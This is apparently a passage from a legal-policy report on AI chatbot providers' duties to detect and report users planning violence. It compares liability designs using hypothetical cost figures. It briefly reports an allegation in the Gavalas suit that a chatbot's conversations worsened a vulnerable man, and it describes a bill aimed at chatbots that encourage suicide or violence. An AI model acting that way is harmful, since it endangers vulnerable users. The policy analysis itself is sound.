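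The outcomes of a few cases are public. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, deputies contacted the woman and found that he had been sending her harassing messages, many of which she had saved. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. According to a Korean report, 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), his lawyer said he owned none of the guns he had boasted about. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but OpenAI's report led police to a victim and to evidence from outside the chatbot.

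The second case is harder to judge. Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He was held for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet, and he denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida deputies also received only one side of the conversation. Without the replies, police may be unable to tell a plan from a story the user and the model were writing together. OpenAI still cites the Brazilian arrest as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) credits it with preventing potential harm.

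Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans, appeals and child-safety reports, but not for referrals over violence, though at least some have taken place. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals within six weeks and criticizes the company for publishing no threshold for either.

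The San Francisco Focal, a local news site, says in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and the company handed over users' identities even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. If the account is right, it is the clearest example so far of defensive reporting by an AI company, although an employer may also call the police to protect its staff, regardless of any risk of lawsuits.

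Providers have also begun to block more. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons even if nothing suggested violent intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that all users, including historians and journalists as well as would-be imitators, will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Adults whom its software mistakes for teenagers will have to prove their age. These measures affect far more people than 200 referrals do, but each is a much smaller burden on the user.

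### Who pays for false alarms

In the best-documented case of harm from a wrongful flag, a San Francisco father used his phone in 2021 to photograph his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that he had lost his email, family photographs and phone number, so the police officer who cleared him could not reach him by phone. Google still refused to restore the account. A company that fears liability for missing a dangerous user has little reason to reconsider such a decision, even after the police have cleared the person.

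In 2025, the Associated Press reported on Gaggle, a company whose software scans pupils' school accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, the software flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged nearly two thirds to be nothing of concern. In Tennessee, where the law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke in an online chat, and she spent a night in jail. Chatbot users write jokes and angry remarks too, so a strict reporting duty on AI providers could harm them in similar ways. Lior also expects many false positives because violent rhetoric is so common online.

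Some people may respond to the threat of being reported by hiding what they think. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1.2 million users a week have conversations that suggest suicidal planning. It does not report people to the police for endangering only themselves, but a frightened user may not know that. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) argues that people who fear monitoring will censor themselves, and that those who most need help will become harder to find.

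Nobody has measured this effect among chatbot users. The closest evidence comes from the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after the 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance. If talking to a chatbot calms some angry people, frightening them away could lead to deaths, as Edwards suggested about therapy. But the chatbot's benefit is uncertain, and the plaintiff in *Gavalas* alleges that conversations with one made a vulnerable man worse.

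If police spent two hours on each report, 100,000 reports a month would occupy about 1,250 officers full time. A visit can also go badly, because officers arrive expecting an armed man and may find someone who is just confused.

### Whether human review solves the problem

A provider can avoid most of these problems by reviewing flags and reporting only the most serious. In the running example, reviewers clear 98% of the flagged innocent people and still report 80% of the flagged planners. OpenAI's modest number of referrals suggests that its review works similarly.

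Banks review their alerts too, but in the Bank Policy Institute's survey they turned about 4% of alerts into reports, and the police followed up on few of those. In Takáts's model, the bank has already examined the transfer before it decides whether to report it, so review does not remove the temptation to report too much. An employee who will lose her job over a missed attack, and hear nothing about a wrongful report, will report doubtful cases. Suppose this fear leads reviewers to report 10% of the innocent users they review instead of 2%, and 90% of the planners instead of 80%. They would catch nine more planners a month and report 8,000 more innocent people, and the share of reports that were correct would fall from 3.5% to 0.8%.

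Review also needs enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If the law punished only missed cases, it would be cheaper for a provider with such a backlog to send the whole queue to the police than to hire more reviewers.

A higher reporting threshold protects innocent users but leaves some dangerous ones unreported. OpenAI says it did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker because her conversations fell below its threshold, and the lawsuits that followed give other providers a reason to set theirs lower.

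## Rules that change what a provider gains by looking

Lawmakers can change which choice is cheapest for a provider. To compare their options, suppose three companies each have the 100 million users and 100 planners assumed earlier, and scanning for violence would produce the same 100,090 flags a month at each. A careful provider reviews every flag and mistakenly clears 18 planners. An unmonitored provider does not scan for violence. An indiscriminate provider sends every flag to the police unread, at $10 a report. The dollar figures below rest on these assumptions and the earlier ones about attacks and juries, unless they come from a statute or a bill.

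### Actual knowledge and wilful blindness

The clearest American example of an actual-knowledge rule is Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, on child sexual abuse material. It requires a company to report to the national clearing house once it has "actual knowledge of any facts or circumstances" that make a violation apparent. Congress has kept that standard while raising the penalties. The same words appear in the current text, in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, and in the official edition, in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022).

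The company must know the facts but need not know that they amount to a crime. If Congress used this wording for planned violence, a provider whose reviewer read the gunman's messages would know the facts even if the reviewer missed the plan. The dispute would be over whether the plan was apparent from those facts.

The duty covers only apparent violations. If the facts indicate that an offence "may be planned or imminent", the company may report it but does not have to. The survivors' complaint is about that kind of warning. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure and up to $1 million for a later one. Section 2258A also states that companies do not have to monitor their users or scan for violations. Section 2258B protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports,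 except in cases of intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness.

Under a rule like this, the careful provider would not be fined for an honest mistake. But if courts also let victims claim damages, it would pay $5 million a month on the earlier assumptions, because juries would sometimes decide that its reviewers must have understood what they read. The unmonitored provider would pay nothing, even if the rule also covered wilful blindness. The indiscriminate provider would pay $1 million in reporting costs.

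Some members of Congress want to extend this model. Park (2025) analyses the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would make online services report certain drug crimes and would prohibit deliberate blindness to them. Park argues that the two rules together would push companies into large-scale automated searches, because a company that did not look could no longer feel safe. Recognizing drug crime depends heavily on context, so it is a closer comparison to planned violence than a known image is.

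Canada's reporting law for child abuse material applies when an internet service has "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has used it for an offence. That standard is closer to "reason to know", and the law does not require companies to search either. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to report abuse material they have "detected", which it defines as becoming aware of the material, including through the service's own "systems or processes". British courts may therefore find it easier than American ones to treat a software match as awareness.

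### Why American law leaves scanning voluntary

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read someone's messages. It does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. Stanford CIS (2020), a research centre at Stanford Law School, says this is why companies' scanning for child abuse images has to be voluntary. If Congress ordered companies to scan, a court could treat them as agents of the government and their scans as warrantless searches. Prosecutors might then be unable to use the messages at trial.

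A company can become a government agent without being ordered to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022), even the optional tests were government searches because the rules overrode state law and private agreements, entitled the regulator to some of the results, and set consequences for workers who refused. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable because of the danger to rail passengers. A government that required scanning for violence would make a similar safety argument, but it would be defending searches of everyone's conversations instead of tests on workers in dangerous jobs.

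Lower courts have generally held that the existing child-abuse law does not turn providers that choose to scan into government agents. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that a duty to report, together with immunity for reporting, did not make AOL a government agent when it chose to scan email. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out* describes a similar ruling about the messaging service Kik, where the defendant had not shown that the clearing house encouraged Kik to use its scanning software. The article also warns that companies acting at the government's direction may face civil suits. In an opinion published by FindLaw, Wisconsin's highest court held that Google acted privately when its software scanned a man's files and an employee opened the flagged ones.

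The law firm ZwillGen (2026) reports that in *United States v. Lowers* the Fourth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment limits the government's access to a user's files even if the user accepted terms allowing the company to scan them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* lists how the Amendment applies to chatbot histories as one of two unsettled issues.

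Compelled scanning for violence would be harder to defend than compelled scanning for known images. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a chemical test that could reveal only whether a powder was cocaine, because nobody has a right to possess cocaine privately. A hash match comes close to that test. A violence classifier whose flags are wrong 99.9% of the time mostly reveals lawful, private writing such as novels, jokes and expressions of grief.

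The Congressional Research Service warned Congress that even incentives to search might count as government encouragement under *Skinner*. The privacy group EPIC makes this objection to the STOP CSAM Act, a bill that would combine liability for recklessness with wider reporting duties. EPIC argues that the liability would create a duty to search and the reporting duties would require companies to tell the police what they find, so companies would become government agents.

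A negligence duty to look for violent users might lead to the same challenge, though the pressure to look would come from private lawsuits instead of a regulator. The challenge would mainly hurt prosecutions of people whom police arrest before an attack, because the messages may be most of the evidence. After a shooting, there is usually plenty of other evidence.

### "Should have known" without further guidance

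An open-ended "should have known" test already applies wherever a court recognises a duty to look and leaves a jury to decide what a careful company would have found. California has strengthened it slightly. The state's AB 316 stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). If a second model dismissed the alert on the gunman's account before anyone saw it, the provider could not defend itself in California merely by saying that the model acted alone. It could still argue that the shooting was unforeseeable or that opening the alert would have changed nothing.

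On the earlier assumptions about juries and hindsight, the provider that reviews carefully pays the most under this test, at $6.5 million a month. The provider that doesn't monitor pays $2.5 million, and the one that reports everything pays $1 million. Even if juries made no mistakes, careful review would still cost $2 million and reporting everything only $1 million, so something would also have to discourage unread reports.

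A narrower version replaces "should have known" with recklessness. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of 2025, would punish companies that offer chatbots "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that the chatbots encourage, among other things, suicide or imminent violence. The bill covers what the chatbot writes, so it would help the survivors only if the chatbot had encouraged the gunman.

### A duty to run a reasonable monitoring programme

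Lawmakers could instead judge a provider's monitoring system as a whole and protect the provider when it makes an honest mistake about one user. Company law in Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, treats directors similarly. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), directors are liable for poor oversight only after a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The court did not have to decide whether the directors should have known about a particular batch.

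British criminal law has a comparable rule for fraud. Since September 2025, a large organisation without reasonable prevention procedures commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, even if its managers did not know about it. A provider's customers are not its associates, so the rule does not apply to their misuse. The Online Safety Act comes closer to covering it, since it requires services to run proportionate systems against illegal content.

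California's SB 243 bars operators of companion chatbots from letting them talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue. This process duty does not cover users who plan to hurt other people. Yao describes another California law, SB 53, as imposing safety frameworks, incident reporting and risk management on frontier developers, which train the most powerful models. SB 53 concerns catastrophes such as more than 50 deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build, so a shooting would normally fall outside it. The law also penalises large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own published frameworks, so a cautious company's lawyers may advise it to promise less.

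A programme duty changes the evidence as well as the standard. A regulator can establish, before anyone gets hurt, that a company has no monitoring programme, so a provider no longer benefits from lacking records that victims could find. But the fine must be large enough to make hiring reviewers worthwhile. Reviewing every flag costs the careful provider $24 million a year. A fine of $850,000 or $1 million would be much cheaper, but the Online Safety Act's maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue would not be cheaper for most companies of this size.

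Critics usually object that companies build compliance systems for show. In a 2003 article, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec called this "cosmetic compliance" and found little evidence that corporate compliance programmes reduced wrongdoing. A regulator could test a programme for detecting planned violence by planting invented conversations in the review queue. If reviewers recognise 80% of people planning violence, they will find at least 20 of 30 planted cases about 97% of the time. If they recognise only half, they will do so about 5% of the time. This tests how well people review what the detector flags, and the same method could test the detector. However, invented conversations may be easier to recognise than real ones.

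Under this design, the careful provider would pay for its reviewers but nothing for the 18 planners they cleared in good faith. Similarly, under their manual, American bank examiners generally should not criticise a bank for one missed report unless the failure was significant or in bad faith. An indiscriminate provider would break the rule if the programme had to include human review. But survivors of an attack by one of those 18 planners would receive nothing. In the United States, a direct order to run such a programme would also raise the *Skinner* problem, so Congress might prefer to offer a defence to companies that choose to run one. The Congressional Research Service's warning about incentives applies even to that version, though with less force.

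### Liability regardless of knowledge

Strict liability would remove the dispute over what a provider knew or should have known. The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, and one of his arguments, as Ramakrishnan describes it, is that the rule would make causation easier to prove. In a negligence case over a skipped safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model produced its answer. Under strict liability, the victim would need to show only that the model caused the harm.

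Weil also argues that negligence law examines how carefully a company did something and tends to neglect whether it should have done it at all. That matters if a model has a danger that no known precaution removes. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do treat releasing a product as careless in itself. He cites a Pennsylvania case on drugs too harmful for anyone to use, and an English judge's remark that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

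Ramakrishnan argues that courts already relax the causation rules when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The Second Circuit held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of injury more likely, and that injury then happens, a judge or jury may infer that the act caused it. The survivors could try to counter the estimate that opening an alert prevents only 24% of attacks with this reasoning. It would help them get to a jury, though a jury that believed the estimate should still find against them.

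Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for misuse mainly because it would cover too much. Suppose a model teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, or makes sending email so easy that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. He thinks virtually every court would refuse to make the developer pay simply for releasing the model. General-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that had to bear all the costs of misuse might withdraw a service that is good for society. He adds that such a wide range of possible misuse would be hard to insure against.

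The strength of this objection depends on how much the provider has to pay. Suppose it had to pay for every attack that a user planned with its chatbot.

| Provider | Losses from attacks each month | Cost of reviews and reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Careful | $39.2 million | $2.0 million | $41.2 million |
| Indiscriminate | $36.5 million | $1.0 million | $37.5 million |

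Careful review costs the provider about 41 cents a user each month. A company could probably recover that from subscribers, though perhaps not from free users, and the figure covers only shootings, which are one kind of misuse. The table also supports Shavell's result that strict liability makes investigating worthwhile, since looking saves the provider $8.8 million a month. But reporting everything saves even more, because the provider pays for the harm from attacks and not for the harm to the 100,000 innocent people it reports. Careful review becomes cheapest only if each report costs the provider more than about $48, or if the volume of reports reduces the share of attacks that police avert from 30% to below about 22%.

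A provider's incentive to look also depends on whether victims can find out that its chatbot was involved. If the unmonitored provider keeps no records and victims can connect it to only one attack in 20, it pays $2.5 million, far less than the careful provider. Looking becomes cheaper only if victims can trace more than about 82% of attacks. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about releasing a model's weights, since victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if he ran it on his own computer than if the provider's servers logged his requests. Strict liability therefore rewards the riskier form of release. Under negligence, he says, a developer must also consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

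Strict liability covers only harm the chatbot caused, whereas monitoring can also prevent attacks the chatbot had nothing to do with. The table assumes that the provider pays for both. If only one attack in ten would not have happened without the chatbot, strict liability would reduce the careful provider's saving on attacks from $10.8 million to about $1.1 million, which is less than the cost of review. Review would save the provider money only if that share exceeded about 19%.

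### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes a form of strict liability that covers software. A manufacturer is liable for death, injury and certain other damage caused by a defective product, whether or not it was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's explanatory recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The rules take effect through each member state's legislation and cover products that companies first market or use from 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

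Any injured person can claim, so the two survivors would not need to be customers. The gunman's crime would not reduce what the provider owed them if a defect in its product had also caused their injuries. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

They would first have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A chatbot does not seem defective merely because a man talked to it before a shooting. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot had helped him plan, though the provider could cite the Court of Justice's 2021 *Krone* ruling. In that case, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive's recitals also state that information is not a product. A court would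 have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is more like a newspaper column or the behaviour of a machine.

The provider's own knowledge hardly matters. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control, as a hosted chatbot does, the manufacturer must prove this for the whole period of control. A company therefore gains nothing by not testing its model if testing would have revealed the problem.

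*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the older directive, concerned patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The High Court held that this defence was unavailable once it was known that some blood carried the virus, even though no test could yet identify the infected bags. A provider is in a similar position if it knows that its detector misses some dangerous users but doesn't know which ones. The survivors would still have to persuade a court that an imperfect detector makes a chatbot defective, whereas infected blood was plainly defective.

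The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. Because the order covers only evidence the defendant has, a provider that deleted its logs on schedule may have nothing to disclose. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely.

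Two other proposals differ in how far they depart from fault-based liability. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025, would have made negligence claims easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products.

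### Immunity in return for certification

The opposite approach frees a provider from liability for users' crimes if it meets agreed standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would have a safe harbour from all tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

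Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, but a power company is liable if a line it neglected starts a fire. He argues that almost any harm from a technology with so many uses is foreseeable, and that juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards case by case. He also notes that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

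The telephone comparison works better for a general-purpose model than for a flagged conversation. A telephone company does not normally listen to calls, while a chatbot processes every message and writes the replies. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a governance system might encourage. If the private bodies required such monitoring, the careful provider would be protected when its reviewers made honest mistakes, and the unmonitored and indiscriminate providers could not be certified.

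Whether a provider would join the safe harbour depends on what it expects to pay without a certificate. Under the unpredictable "should have known" rule, the unmonitored provider expects to pay $2.5 million a month. Certification would require it to spend $2 million on review, so it would join only if the remaining costs of certification were below $500,000 a month. Under an actual-knowledge rule, it would have no financial reason to join. The indiscriminate provider, which pays only $1 million, would stay out under either rule.

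Victims would lose out under Ball's plan. If the provider in the survivors' case had been certified and merely careless, the survivors would have no claim, and the plan does not include a compensation fund for them. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an earlier essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, explored letting AI companies and their customers divide risks by contract, in some cases with provisions for compensating third parties. A reader objected that this missed the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger it has no contract with.

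Certifiers might also compete by being lenient. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every company it had certified. That gives companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it would also punish careful companies for a competitor's failure, and a commission might hesitate to expose a whole industry to lawsuits. Ball acknowledges that certifiers would need to recruit from the firms they audit, and suggests divestment rules and limits on industry staff.

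The exception for recklessness would also make a company's knowledge an issue in court again. Survivors would look for emails showing that managers knew about the unread queue, and a certified company might again prefer that nobody wrote such emails. Ball offers weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents below $500 million in property damage, or a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. Under the presumption, survivors could still sue, but it would be harder for them to win.

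Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish specified information about the model. California's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed legal benefits for developers certified by private bodies. OpenAI supported a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The White House went further, recommending that states not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use, whether or not the developers are certified.

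### Records, safety reviews and reports

How well each design works depends on what evidence survives. Yao proposes that whoever controls an AI agent's logging should keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and system state. If logs are missing or the company designed them selectively, a court could infer that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, or require the company to disprove the claim. Yao writes about AI agents that cause harm themselves, but the argument also applies to misuse monitoring, because the provider controls the evidence and has the most to lose from it.

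This goes beyond the federal rule on lost electronic records, which depends on the company's intent. Even a small effect on case outcomes might change behaviour. On the earlier figures, looking becomes cheaper than not looking once victims of a provider that doesn't look win more than 13% of their cases instead of 5%. But an inference from missing logs would have to cover records that a company never created, or a provider that doesn't look would escape it.

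A retention rule could be narrow. Section 2258A requires a company to preserve the material in its reports for one year, up from 90 days before 2024. A similar rule for violence flags would cover about 100,000 of the assumed provider's 100 million users each month, and the company could delete everyone else's conversations as quickly as privacy law required. The rule would not help plaintiffs suing a company with no detector, and it would conflict with zero data retention agreements. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but a general chatbot is not normally in that category.

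Companies also hesitate to examine their own failures, for the reasons Wagner gave about untested chemicals. In other dangerous industries, regulators require tests that companies might otherwise avoid. Ramakrishnan thinks that AI lacks a comparable regime and that strict liability would not solve the problem, because juries would still award more when they saw evidence that the company was to blame.

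One remedy is to keep internal reviews out of court. American judges have been reluctant to do this on their own. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to hand them over. It reasoned that companies have plenty of reasons to review safety even without this protection, and that they rarely expect such reviews to stay confidential. Congress did this for medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send analyses of their errors to approved organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still get the patient's medical records.

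The same division could work for misuse detection. A provider's study of how many attack planners its reviewers miss would be confidential, but the survivors could still obtain the alert on the gunman's account and the record of who opened it. They would lose some of their best evidence of the provider's general knowledge that its reviewers miss such users, so the protection would be easier to justify if a regulator could read the study.

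Texas has enacted a more limited protection. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage violence, self-harm or crime. A company is not liable under the Act if somebody else misused its system, or if it discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so these defences do not stop victims from suing for negligence.

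Laws often protect good-faith reports. Besides Section 2258B, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers a company that "in good faith, believes" an emergency exists, and Canada's child-abuse reporting law protects good-faith reports from civil suits. Without some protection, a careful provider could be sued both by a person it reported and by the victims of someone it didn't. But complete immunity removes one of the few deterrents to over-reporting. A legislature could protect only reports that a trained person had reviewed, which would leave providers that report indiscriminately liable for at least some of the harm they cause.

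### The wording in force and under discussion

| Law or bill | Words about knowledge | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| US Section 2258A (in force) | "actual knowledge of any facts or circumstances" | Actual knowledge |
| Canadian child-abuse reporting law (in force) | "reasonable grounds to believe" | Actual knowledge, with a lower threshold |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 (in force) | "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion" | Actual knowledge, with a lower threshold |
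| US trafficking statute (in force) | "knew or should have known" | "Should have known" |
| GUARD Act (US bill, 2025) | "knowing or with reckless disregard" | Between actual knowledge and "should have known" |
| UK Online Safety Act (in force) | "reasonable grounds to infer" that content is illegal | Monitoring programme |
| California SB 243 (in force) | None for self-harm protocols | Monitoring programme |
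| EU Product Liability Directive (new products from 9 December 2026) | "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" | Liability regardless of knowledge |
| Texas AI law (in force) | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" | Limited immunity for users' misuse |

None of these laws requires an AI provider to search private conversations for planned violence and compensate victims if it searches badly.

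### How the designs treat the three providers

The figures are monthly costs to the provider. For the programme and certification designs, they assume that the standards require human review of flags.

| Design | Looks carefully and errs | Does not look | Reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge plus wilful blindness | $5 million, because reviewers' knowledge can be used against it | $0 | $1 million |
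| Unpredictable "should have known" | $6.5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Monitoring programme with protection for honest mistakes | $2 million | A fine, which must exceed $2 million a month to work | $1 million plus a fine |
| Strict liability for every attack a user plans | $41.2 million | $50 million if victims trace every attack, $2.5 million if they trace one in 20 | $37.5 million |
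| Immunity in return for certification | $2 million plus the other costs of certification | No certificate, so the ordinary rule applies: $0 to $2.5 million | No certificate, so $1 million |
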